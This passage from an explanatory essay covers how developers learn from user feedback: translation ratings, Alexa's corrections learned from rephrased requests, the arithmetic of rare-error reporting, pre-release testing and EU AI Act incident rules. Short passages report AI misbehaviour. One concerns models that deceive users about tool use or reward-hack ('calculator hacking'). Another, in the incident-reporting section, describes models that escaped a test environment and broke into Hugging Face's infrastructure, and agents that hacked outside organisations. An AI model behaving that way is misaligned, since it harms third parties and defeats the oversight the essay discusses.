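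Star ratings can work better outside eBay. Paonessa and colleagues collected one-to-five-star ratings from users of an online demonstration that turns Swiss German speech into written Standard German. The users had no instructions, and the researchers call their ratings inconsistent, but across 691 sentences the ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.65 with standard automatic measures of quality. These users had presumably spoken the sentences themselves, so they knew what the text should say, and there was no product they could mistakenly rate instead of the translation.

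### Would a better question help?

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) found that people agreed with each other about as much when scoring translations as when choosing the better of two, although choosing is often suggested because it seems easier. The participants were university students who knew both German and English. Sixteen rated 800 translations of TED talks on a five-point scale, and fourteen others chose between the same translations in pairs. Agreement was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for pairs, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can treat four stars against five as a small disagreement.

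Cleaning the ratings made a bigger difference than changing the question. Adjusting for strict and generous raters increased alpha from 0.23 to 0.28. Some translations appeared twice, which showed how consistent each student was. Keeping only the eight most consistent students increased alpha further to 0.51. A similar selection for the pairs left five students and an alpha of 0.39. eBay would have struggled to do this because two thirds of its titles had only one rating and few shoppers will rate the same title twice.

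The 800 rated translations were enough to train a model that predicted ratings, and training a translation system with this model raised its score from 27.0 to 28.1 BLEU. The pairs raised it to 27.8. However, the predictor also learned from 90,000 translations with automatic scores, and the results include no run with shuffled ratings, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the students' ratings.

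In *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018) proposed that users highlight a correct part of a translation instead of rating it with stars. They expected highlighting to be more intuitive than star ratings and less sensitive to a user's mood or view of the website. They had no real highlights, so they simulated them by finding the longest stretch that matched a human translation.

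The English-Spanish experiment also used shopping text, and the starting system scored 32.7 BLEU. Training on its own translations without feedback raised the score to 35.6, the best whole-sentence feedback raised it to 36.2, and the highlights raised it to 38.8. In a German example, the system had translated "vorüber" correctly as "over" in three of nine training sentences, and the highlights rewarded those three. It then translated "Die Krise ist vorüber" as "The crisis is over", while the system without feedback produced "The crisis is above all".

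Missing highlights did little damage, and the score was 38.9 when a quarter of them were left out. Wrong highlights were more harmful. When half were wrong, the score fell to 35.6, the same as with no feedback. This is a concern for errors that read well, such as "by Friday", which the tenant in Leipzig would have highlighted.

Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, later tried a related task with real people. Ten paid participants, mostly students of translation, marked incorrect words in some German translations of TED talks and corrected other translations. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. Training on roughly a thousand marked sentences raised the system's score from 23.9 to 24.6 BLEU, and a similar number of corrected sentences gave the same result. Random marks gave 24.1, so most of the gain depended on what people had marked.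 Agreement between the participants was low, with an alpha of only 0.20, so poor agreement alone can't explain eBay's failure.

Those participants could all read both languages, which many shoppers can't. For people who read only one, extra information may help more than a different question. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked such people to decide whether a translation was good enough to share. They decided better when they could see it translated back into the original language, and better still with a table of questions and answers for comparing the two texts. Highlighting the errors made no significant difference.

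### The control in later research

Most of eBay's improvement came from in-domain text, which developers can now give a system more directly, without ratings or clicks. *Enhancing E-commerce Product Title Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system that finds similar products with text in both languages and adds them to a language model's prompt as examples. This improved a measure of character overlap by up to 15.3% in languages that the model didn't primarily support.

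The test with shuffled ratings remains more useful than the system it was designed to evaluate. In a related experiment in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) gave every translation the same reward, regardless of quality. Their system still improved from 30.31 to 30.72 BLEU, compared with 30.73 when the reward reflected translation quality. They suspected that training had mostly made the system's most likely words even more likely.

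Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that rewards matter when the system has something new to learn. They took a system trained on other kinds of text and adapted it to TED talks. A constant reward left it at 20.35 BLEU, and simulated rewards for good translations raised it to as much as 27.08. This fits the eBay simulation, in which accurate ratings also helped a system adapt to unfamiliar text.

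The same puzzle has since appeared in language models trained on mathematics. According to *Spurious Rewards*, a model from the Qwen family gained 21.4 percentage points on a maths test after training with random rewards, and 29.1 points with correct ones. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gain from random rewards mainly to the model having already seen the test problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the model improved steadily only with correct rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the starting model also matters, since two versions of one model trained on the same answers and the same random rewards ended up with different results.

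## Alexa: corrections learned from users who rephrase

When Amazon's voice assistant Alexa gets a request wrong, many people ask again in different words. Amazon can learn more from the second attempt than from a star rating, because the rephrased request suggests that the first one failed and often shows what the customer wanted.

*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2020) describes how Alexa learned corrections from users who rephrased their requests. Amazon Science's *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects* reported that the system was correcting millions of requests every week.

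At the time, Alexa handled a request in two main steps. A speech recogniser turned the sound into text, and a language-understanding program turned the text into a command. Either step could go wrong. The recogniser turned "play Imagine Dragons", a request for a rock band, into "play maj and dragons". The language-understanding program failed on "don't ever play that song again", although it could handle "thumbs down this song". Customers also made mistakes, such as asking for "Island 90.5" when they wanted the radio station Island 98.5.

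The correction system works between the two steps. It replaces the text of a request that usually fails with text that usually succeeds, so engineers don't have to retrain either program.

### From logs to a correction

The system first divides three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers into sessions. A session is a series of requests from one customer to one device, with no more than 45 seconds between consecutive requests.

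The system then looks up how Alexa interpreted each request. Alexa interprets both "play Despicable Me" and "put on Despicable Me" as a command to play the music of that name. Grouping requests by interpretation lets the system combine evidence from people who use different words. Even after this grouping, there were about a million interpretations.

Each session ends in either failure or success. It is a failure if the customer's last word is something like "stop", or if Alexa's last reply is something like "Sorry, I can't find the artist maj and dragons." Every other session counts as a success. (Ponnusamy and colleagues call "stop" explicit feedback, but the customer is giving an order rather than a judgement, so it is implicit feedback in the sense used here.)

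The system combines the sessions into a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current one. It calculates each probability by counting:

probability that B follows A = number of times B followed A / number of times A occurred

In the paper's example, three customers want the album *Despicable Me*, which Alexa misinterprets as "stickable me". The published probabilities fit three sessions like these, where A, B and C are wrong interpretations and D is the right album:

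- A → A → failure
- A → B → D → success
- A → C → D → success

A occurs four times. It is followed once each by A, B, C and failure, so each has a probability of 1/4. B and C always lead to D, and D always leads to success. If p is the probability that a customer who starts at A eventually reaches D, then

p = (1/4 × p) + (1/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0)

which gives p = 2/3. A itself never led directly to success, so the system learns to replace A with D.

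For a real request, the system compares every interpretation that customers went on to try. It multiplies the average number of times they reached each interpretation by its probability of leading directly to success, then picks the one with the highest result. If that is the original request, the system doesn't change it. Customers usually succeed or give up within a few attempts, so the search stops after five steps.

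Three sessions would not be enough in practice, because Amazon required a minimum number of customers and interactions. This minimum makes the probabilities more reliable but excludes errors that few people encounter.

### Storing and withdrawing a fix

The system stores each correction as a pair of texts, such as "play maj and dragons" and "play imagine dragons". Whenever the first text comes in, Alexa uses the second instead. The same kind of stored exception could have fixed the lift notice in Leipzig, but here no engineer has to write it.

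A daily job recalculates the corrections from recent logs. When an old correction conflicts with a new one, the system uses the new one. A separate check compares how often the request goes wrong with and without the replacement, and blocks replacements that perform significantly worse.

By 2021, when Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues published a longer account, *Feedback-based self-learning in large-scale conversational AI agents*, the check ran every four hours. In one example, the system had shortened "play walk hard by dewey cox" to "play walk hard". The original had failed six times out of eight and the replacement eight times out of 24, so the replacement stayed. The check removes a replacement only if it is doing worse than the original, so a doubtful one also stays until enough evidence builds up against it.

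### Twelve improvements for each deterioration

Annotators examined 5,679 pairs and judged 93.4% of the corrections accurate. About twelve improved the customer's experience for each one that made it worse. The paper gives examples of both:

| Request as Alexa transcribed it | Replacement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| play shadow by lady gaga | play shallow by lady gaga | Good |
| play sirius x. m. chill | play channel fifty three on sirius x. m. | Good |
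| turn the volume to half | volume five | Good |
| play swaggy playlist | shuffle my songs | Bad |
| play carter five by lil wayne | play carter four by lil wayne | Bad |

For comparison, the researchers trained a neural network on pairs of failed requests and successful rephrasings. It was right only 55.2% of the time on the same requests. Unlike the Markov chain, it had no data on how often each rephrasing occurred, and it couldn't identify requests that should be left unchanged.

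Amazon then ran an A/B test for over two weeks. Among the requests that the system rewrote, defects, meaning replies that left the customer dissatisfied, fell by more than 30%. Three months after the launch, 11.8 replacements performed significantly better than the original request for each one that performed significantly worse. This ratio counts each pair of original and replacement once, regardless of how many people use it.

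A model counted these defects by estimating customers' dissatisfaction from what they said and how Alexa replied. *RoBERTaIQ* (Gupta, Fan and colleagues, 2021) describes a later model of this kind, which learned from about 500,000 conversations labelled by experts. In one example, a customer says "play hello" and gets a song by Pop Smoke. The reply counts as a defect if she asks for "hello by Adele" six seconds later, but not if she asks after a minute, because then she presumably wanted to hear both songs.

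Experts seem to be reasonable judges of such exchanges. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), eight people carried out set tasks with Alexa and rated its replies. Annotators' ratings of the replies correlated at 0.76 with the users' own, compared with -0.05 for eBay's shoppers and annotators. The Alexa correlation fell to 0.36 when users and annotators rated the whole conversation so far. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023) likewise found that a conversation's quality isn't simply the combined quality of its parts, so a count of bad replies can miss some of what annoyed the customer.

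As Meta did with hearts, Amazon used similar signals to find improvements and to test them. If a replacement plays the wrong song and the customer puts up with it, both the Markov chain and the dissatisfaction model may record a success. It is therefore reassuring that annotators found twelve improvements per deterioration, very close to the model's 11.8.

### What people settle for

The Markov chain counts the absence of a complaint as success, so a customer who gets the wrong song and leaves the room looks the same as one who gets the right song. Amazon Science describes a somewhat stricter rule for music, in which the song has to play for a substantial time to count as a success.

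In *Interpreting Voice Assistant Interaction Quality From Unprompted User Feedback*, Verma and Murari looked for clearer evidence in what Alexa's customers said within 60 seconds of a reply, such as "thanks!" or an angry "just play my music!" They used only remarks with unusually strong feeling. Judged against annotators' labels, their most confident detections were 27% more precise for satisfaction and 72% more precise for dissatisfaction than those from treating every positive or negative tone as feedback. The method still gives no information when customers say nothing, and people sometimes thank a system that has failed them.

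The replacement of *Carter Five* with *Carter Four* shows a different problem. Ponnusamy and colleagues explain that the newer album may have been unavailable for part of the three months. Customers who couldn't get it asked for the older one instead, and those sessions ended in success. The logs look the same whether a customer has found better words for the same request or has given up and asked for something easier. The "swaggy playlist" requests probably became "shuffle my songs" in a similar way. Customers had tried many different things, and most of these attempts had the generic command in common.

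Once the newer album becomes available, the replacement blocks a request that would now succeed. The four-hourly check is supposed to catch this, but it needs recent examples of the request being handled without the replacement. The 2021 paper discusses a remedy that would occasionally try each option at random, favoring options whose estimated failure rate is low or uncertain.

The check missed most of the bad replacements. Annotators estimated from a sample of 921 that 6.4% of distinct replacements were bad, and the check removed only about 12.9% of these. It also removed some good ones, as only 113 of 152 removed replacements were bad. Ponnusamy and colleagues say that these figures would look better if common requests, for which evidence accumulates faster, were given more weight.

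A correction can also be right for most people but wrong for others. "Play imagine" might mean a song by John Lennon or one by Ariana Grande. In *Search based Self-Learning Query Rewrite System in Conversational AI*, Fan, Cho and colleagues (2021) added a second system that can use the customer's own history. For example, it changed "turn on cam" to "turn on kim" for a customer with a device called Kim, although most people who said "cam" meant a camera.

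The second system also finds corrections for requests that don't exactly match a stored text. It searches past requests for similar ones and ranks them by features such as wording, popularity and how often they failed. For example, it replaced "what's the weather forecast for papa michigan" with "weather report for paw paw michigan", which names a real place. In A/B tests, adding the general search to the original system reduced defects by another 13%, and adding personal histories reduced them by a further 4%.

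### Fixes that erase their own evidence

A correction can also disappear because it works. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, illustrate this with "play team", a request for a song by Lorde that Alexa often mishears as "play theme".

Suppose "play theme" fails 70 times out of 100, and many customers then ask for "team by lorde". The system learns the correction and starts making it automatically. Now 95 out of 100 requests end without a complaint. But the log contains only what Alexa heard from the customer, so it shows "play theme" followed by success. When the system recalculates, "play theme" seems to work well, and the correction seems unnecessary.

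When a correction works, customers stop rephrasing, so the system no longer gets evidence for the correction and drops it. Customers then start getting the wrong song again, and they rephrase until there is enough evidence for the system to relearn the correction.

Recording every replacement as if the customer had said it would preserve the evidence for a good correction, but it causes trouble when the replacement is bad. With a good correction, the log would show "play theme", "play team by lorde" and success. But suppose "play la da dee" works until Alexa starts changing it to "play lady", and the customer has to say "play la da dee by cody simpson" to get the right song. In the log, "play la da dee" would look like a bad request, even though the replacement was at fault. The system may recover slowly or not at all.

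The researchers' remedy is to decide how much weight to give each replacement in the log. It uses three numbers:

- α is the estimated probability that the replacement works better than the original request.
- β = α^ρ, where ρ measures how similar the replacement is to the customer's next request, in spelling and sound, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- γ = 1 − α × β is the weight given to a version of the log that leaves the replacement out.

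If a replacement probably works (α = 0.9) and the customer moves on to something unrelated (ρ = 0), then β = 1 and γ = 0.1, so the system mostly keeps the replacement in the record, which preserves the evidence that the fix is needed. If the replacement probably doesn't work (α = 0.1) and the customer immediately tries something very similar (ρ = 1), then β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, so the system almost completely ignores the replacement.

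The system estimates α by comparing the dissatisfaction model's scores for the request with and without the replacement. It uses the customer's own history if there is enough, and otherwise data from all customers. If that is also too sparse, it uses the usual effect of similar changes, such as adding an artist's name.

Amazon tested the new system against the old one for nearly six weeks, in six languages. The reduction in defects ranged from 22.7% in German to 31.2% in French, and was 25.8% in English. One French correction now gave both the title and the artist of the album *Dimanche à Bamako*, and a German one now changed the misheard "lenas x." to the rapper "lil nas x." instead of "lil nas you".

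Some of this improvement came from a second change, which condensed each conversation with follow-up questions into a single request. In a separate evaluation, the researchers measured recall, meaning the share of requests in need of correction that the system identified. The second change alone raised recall by 17 percentage points, the new treatment of replacements alone raised it by 47, and both together raised it by 51. When the researchers repeatedly retrained the old and new systems on new feedback, the old one got worse at choosing corrections and the new one got better.

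The remedy depends heavily on the dissatisfaction model, which supplies α and was apparently also used to count defects in the A/B test. It works less well for rare requests, which provide too little data to compare. A popular correction that suddenly stops working is also hard to remove, because the system may first need to record roughly as many bad experiences as it already has good ones. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest giving recent evidence more weight, and meanwhile rely on separate checks that run more often.

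### Alexa with large language models

Amazon had planned to make self-learning the main way of developing Alexa's models, arguing that customers "know best what they mean and want". It has since rebuilt the assistant around large language models. The new version, Alexa+, became available to everyone in the United States on 4 February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026). The Star's *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025) reports that it combines more than 70 AI models and sends each request to the most suitable one. The head of Alexa explains why the rebuild required a completely new architecture in Automated's *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era* (2026).

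It is unclear whether Alexa+ still uses corrections learned from rephrasing. It probably needs fewer of them, since a language model can interpret "don't ever play that song again" without a stored replacement. Misheard names are harder to fix, especially the names of new songs or the names users give to devices such as a bedroom lamp.

The feedback may also be harder to interpret. According to The Star, Rausch said that early versions might answer a request for a ten-minute kitchen timer with a 500-word essay on the history of kitchen timers. A customer who says "stop" halfway through is dissatisfied, but the timer may be running correctly, and rewording her request would not fix the problem.

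## How many uses it takes before a rare error is fixed

Alexa's correction system ignored errors that too few customers had encountered. Most developers have a similar minimum, even if it is only an engineer's habit of waiting for a third complaint before investigating. A rare error can therefore go unfixed for a long time, even in a widely used product.

### From uses to useful reports

Take one specific error, such as the wrong "by" in the Leipzig lift notice, and suppose that

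- people use the system N times a day,
- the error appears in a share p of those uses,
- the person affected notices it in a share v of cases (the noticing rate),
- people report a share r of the errors they notice (the reporting rate), and
- the maker accepts a share a of the reports as valid.

Then

useful reports per day = N × p × v × r × a

and if the maker needs k useful reports before it acts,

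average wait in days = k / (N × p × v × r × a)

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. A translation app has 10 million uses a day and makes a particular error once in a million uses, or 10 times a day. One affected person in five notices, which is two people a day. Of those, 1% report it, so a report arrives every 50 days. The maker rejects half of the reports, which leaves one accepted report every 100 days. If the maker acts on the third accepted report, the average wait is 300 days, during which the error occurs 3,000 times.

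An app with 10,000 uses a day and the same rates would need 300,000 days, or about 820 years.

Each app needs three billion uses, because only one use in a billion leads to a useful report. At 30 million requests a month, Reverso would have taken more than eight years to reach that number. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people now query language models billions of times a day, so the busiest chatbots could pass three billion uses within days.

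The 300 days are only an average. If each use has a tiny probability q of leading to a useful report, the probability of getting none in n uses is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−nq). Counting in days instead of uses gives the Poisson formula:

probability of no useful report by day t = e^(−λt), where λ = N × p × v × r × a

In the example λ is 0.01. The probability that nobody has sent in a useful report is 74% after 30 days, 37% after 100 days and 5% after 300 days. For a maker that waits for three reports, the formula becomes

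probability of fewer than three by day t = e^(−λt) × (1 + λt + (λt)²/2)

This gives 42% after 300 days and 6% after 600. An unlucky error could easily last two years.

### The number of people affected

The error occurs N × p times a day. Multiplying this by the average wait gives the number of times it occurs before the maker has enough reports:

expected occurrences = k / (v × r × a)

N and p cancel out, so the error always occurs 3,000 times before enough reports come in. A busier app collects its reports sooner but makes the error more often in the meantime. If the error is rarer, it takes longer to come to light and does its damage more slowly. The small app takes eight centuries to make the error 3,000 times, at a rate of once every 100 days.

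The table changes one number at a time and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| Change to the example | Expected occurrences | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 300 days |
| 10,000 uses a day instead of 10 million | 3,000 | 820 years |
| Error in one use in 10,000 instead of one in a million | 3,000 | 3 days |
| People report 6% of noticed errors instead of 1% | 500 | 50 days |
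| Maker acts on the first useful report | 1,000 | 100 days |
| One person in 500 notices instead of one in five | 300,000 | 82 years |

Whether 3,000 occurrences are acceptable depends on the error. Three thousand misread lift notices mean some wasted journeys and a few failed deliveries. If the app drops the "not" from "not suitable for people with a nut allergy", 3,000 is far too many, and a later correction doesn't help the people who have already eaten the food. Even if everybody noticed and reported the error and the maker believed the first report, the formula would still give one occurrence, so feedback can't prevent the first harm.

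As the last row shows, when almost nobody notices an error, the number of uses needed to fix it becomes impractically large. If nobody notices it at all, no amount of use will produce a report. This is a real possibility in medicine, where doctor and patient may each understand only one side of a translation.

Traffic does matter once the reports have arrived. If the repair takes four weeks, the large app makes the error another 280 times in that period, while the small one probably doesn't make it again. A maker with many users therefore has more reason to keep a quick temporary fix ready, such as a stored exception.

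Gaining users is also a poor way to protect them, because doubling their number halves the wait for a fix but doesn't change how many times the error occurs before then. Doubling the reporting rate halves both the wait and the number of occurrences, as does doubling the share of reports accepted or halving the number of reports needed. At the example's rates, collecting the 1,000 suggestions that Bing reportedly required would take a million occurrences.

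### How much people report

The example assumes that the maker accepts half of the reports, which is about the share of suggested edits that the more lenient Reverso annotators approved.

Valid reports about chatbots are harder to recognise because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models that had been trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each request, it complied with 1.6% of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. An engineer who receives a complaint about such an answer may try the prompt ten times, see only good answers, and dismiss the complaint.

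Reporting rates are harder to estimate. The figures from Meta and Reverso are shares of all outputs, whereas r is a share of the errors that people noticed. The Reverso figure (fewer than 0.01% of requests) gives a rough upper limit on r. If users noticed something wrong in just one translation in ten, they gave feedback on at most 0.1% of what they noticed. A rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in the example, would raise the expected occurrences to 30,000.

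Medicine has better data, because many countries ask doctors to report suspected drug side effects, and researchers have compared these reports with what closer monitoring finds. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises the best-known comparison, a 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir of 43 estimates from 37 studies in 12 countries. The median estimate was that 94% of detected side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

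If 94% of side effects go unreported, the reporting rate is 6%, as in the fourth row of the table. This rate doesn't match r exactly, because the treating doctor may have missed some of the side effects that the monitoring picked up. In that case, the 6% reflects poor noticing as well as poor reporting.

Even life-threatening drug reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, and the national monitoring programme received reports of 4% of them. A doctor could hardly overlook this condition, so most of the missing reports must have been lost after doctors noticed it, perhaps because nobody connected it with a drug or filled in the form. Reporting was much better at one Australian centre, where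 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had a report on file.

Chatbot users might report errors more readily than doctors report side effects, because a thumbs-down takes a second and a side-effect form takes much longer. But doctors have training, a professional reason to report and an official place to send the form. The 1% reporting rate in the example may be too low for some products and too high for others, and halving it would double the number of uses needed.

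### Publicity, updates and errors that change form

The formula assumes that users act independently, that each occurrence of the error can be recognised as the same error, and that the system does not change. None of these assumptions holds in real products, and users sometimes benefit as a result.

Publicity helps get rare errors fixed. Once people in Hong Kong were sharing screenshots of Google's mix-up of "sad" and "happy", p no longer described how often the sentence came up, and r was far above 1%.

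Updates mostly make it harder for reports to lead to a fix. If the maker replaces its model every 90 days and restarts the count each time, the probability in the example that three useful reports arrive before the next replacement is only 6%. The new model may happen to lack the error, or, as Raunak and colleagues warned, the error may now appear in a different sentence. If the error is still there, the maker can continue the old count, provided it stored the earlier reports and somebody checks them against the new model.

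Errors that appear in different wordings are the hardest to handle. The tenant's app may also get "closed until May" and "on leave until the 14th" wrong. An engineer who recognises these as one fault can add the reports together. If she treats 100 such sentences as 100 separate faults, each occurs a hundredth as often, and the average wait for each goes from 300 days to 82 years. This is why it helped Alexa's system to group differently worded requests by interpretation before counting them.

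There may also be many rare errors. A thousand unrelated errors, each occurring once in a million uses, together spoil one use in a thousand. For the large app, that is 10,000 bad translations a day, though no single error occurs often enough to attract attention.

Ordinary software has had the same problem for decades. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM analysed how often individual faults in the company's software affected customers. About a third of the faults were so rare that a single installation would encounter each one only once in some 5,000 years of running. A small number of frequent faults, which customers tended to find early, caused most of the trouble. Adams concluded that it was worth installing fixes for the frequent faults even when only other customers had run into them. For most faults discovered after the software had been in use for a long time, he concluded that the typical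 customer did better to wait for the problem to appear, since each fix could introduce new errors.

The same reasoning applies to the lift notice. After 300 days and three good reports, the maker could reasonably decide that retraining would put more sentences at risk than it would fix. But Adams weighs faults by the trouble they cause, and one mistranslated allergy warning can matter more than many misread notices.

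### Looking for the error before users do

The alternative to waiting is to test. A developer who checks n outputs and finds no error has learned something about how common errors can be. If the true share is p, the probability of a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after a clean test of n outputs, the developer can say with 95% confidence that

p < 3 / n

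By the statistical rule of three, if a test of 3,000 sentences finds no errors, the error rate is probably below one in 1,000. The large app could still make up to 10,000 errors a day at that rate. To show that the rate is probably below one in a million, the developer needs three million outputs without an error.

Three million outputs are a lot to check, but far fewer than the three billion uses needed with user feedback. The difference is a factor of 1,000 because in the example only one occurrence in 1,000 leads to a useful report, while a perfect checker catches every one. Real checkers miss some errors. If a checker misses half of them, the developer needs to check twice as many outputs, and if it can't recognise the error at all, a clean result is no evidence that the error is rare.

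The test outputs also have to resemble real use. To try to ensure this, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer and had an unreleased model write a new one. An LLM judge then checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the researchers ran the same judge on real traffic and compared the results.

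The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the replay correctly predicted the direction in 84% of cases. It was less useful when little changed, and for GPT-5.4, assuming the previous model's rates worked about as well overall. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", a way of earning a high score in training without doing what was wanted. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay and the live product, especially in the tools the model could use.

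Williams and colleagues also set a threshold of about 0.003% for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour. By the rule of three, ruling out an error that common takes about 100,000 conversations in which it never appears. An error just below the threshold could still occur almost 300 times a day in a product used 10 million times a day.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as impractical for much rarer errors, those with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It proposes splitting a rare event into a series of steps that are each common enough to measure. For example, if one output in ten comes somewhat close to the error, one in ten of those comes closer still, and so on through six steps, the error has a probability of one in a million.

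Angell and colleagues use a different method, importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it produces harmful answers more readily, draw answers from the copy, and weight each answer to correct for the alteration. An answer that the copy gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for made-up facts and sycophancy. It measures how often a model fails on a given prompt, so the developer still has to think of the prompt.

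In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how a model would respond to prompts nobody had tested. They first measured the probability that each prompt in a small test would produce the bad output. Even when every answer in the test is fine, some prompts are more likely than others to produce a bad one, and the highest probabilities follow a regular pattern.

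Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The tenth worst has a probability of e⁻¹⁰ of producing the bad output, about one in 22,000, and the very worst has a probability of e⁻⁵, about one in 150. With one answer per prompt, the test would almost certainly come out clean. But from the worst 1% of prompts to the worst 0.1%, the exponent has halved from 10 to 5. If it halves again with each further factor of ten, then

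- the worst prompt in 10,000 has a probability of e^(−2.5), or 8%, and
- the worst prompt in 100,000 has a probability of e^(−1.25), or 29%.

A developer who has seen no failures can forecast that one prompt in 100,000 will fail more than a quarter of the time. The method fits a straight line to the ten worst prompts on a suitable scale and extends it. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

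Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is a wide margin, but a test that finds no failures doesn't by itself provide a forecast. Underestimates are the more dangerous errors here because they make a system seem safer than it is. Across all settings, the method underestimated the worst result 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

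The forecasts never extended more than a thousandfold beyond the test, and the test prompts came from the same source as the prompts being forecast. Real users change what they ask, sometimes because they have discovered what the model can do. The developer also needs to know which bad output to look for. A translation company could apply the method to "bis" by collecting 1,000 German sentences that contain it and measuring the probability its system gives to the wrong English word. But it would first have to suspect a problem with "bis", and a single good user report could raise that suspicion.

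### Acting on a single serious incident

Under the European Union's AI Act, one serious incident is enough to require the provider of a high-risk AI system to report it to the authorities. *Article 73* gives the provider at most 15 days after it or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause before it has told the authorities, which limits quick overrides like the one Google may have used in Hong Kong.

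In the formula, the law sets k to 1 and requires the provider to pass the report on. It does less to ensure that incidents are noticed, because the deadlines start only when the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. With a noticing rate of one in five, it would take five incidents on average for anybody to notice one, and more for one to be reported if people who noticed kept it to themselves.

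Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set out their providers' main duties. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, which according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* include employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The amendment did not postpone the reporting duty, which is in a different chapter. But that duty covers only high-risk systems, so it will presumably have little effect until the definition applies. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those that public authorities use have a separate deadline in 2030. The tenant's translation app would probably never count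 as high-risk.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, have a separate duty to report serious incidents. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* places this duty in Article 55. The rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

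In an early case that did not involve users' complaints, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. They argue that the Act covered it but may not cover future ones. By October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the Act applies to a model that escapes while its maker is still testing it.

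## Professional translators as raters

A developer can pay professional translators to look for errors instead of waiting for users to report them. The translators mark an error whether or not it has caused anyone trouble. Their usual method is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of two European research projects between 2012 and 2018. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to machine translation.

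### How MQM scores a translation

The rater sees a whole document next to its translation, in segments of one or more sentences. For each segment, she

1. highlights every error, or the five worst if there are more,
2. gives each error a category, such as mistranslation, omission, grammar, punctuation, terminology or awkward style, and
3. gives it a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader. A minor error is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning. "Neutral" is for things the rater would merely have put differently.

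Each major error adds 5 points to a segment's score, each minor error 1 point, and each minor punctuation error 0.1. Neutral remarks add nothing. If a segment is too garbled for the rater to pick out separate errors, she marks all of it as a "non-translation", which adds 25 points. A score of 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst possible.

Suppose the lift notice in Leipzig had continued "Bitte benutzen Sie die Treppe" (please use the stairs), and the app had produced "The lift will be out of service by Friday. Please use the stair ." A rater might mark three errors:

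| Marked text | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| by | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| stair | Grammar | Minor | 1 |
| space before the full stop | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |

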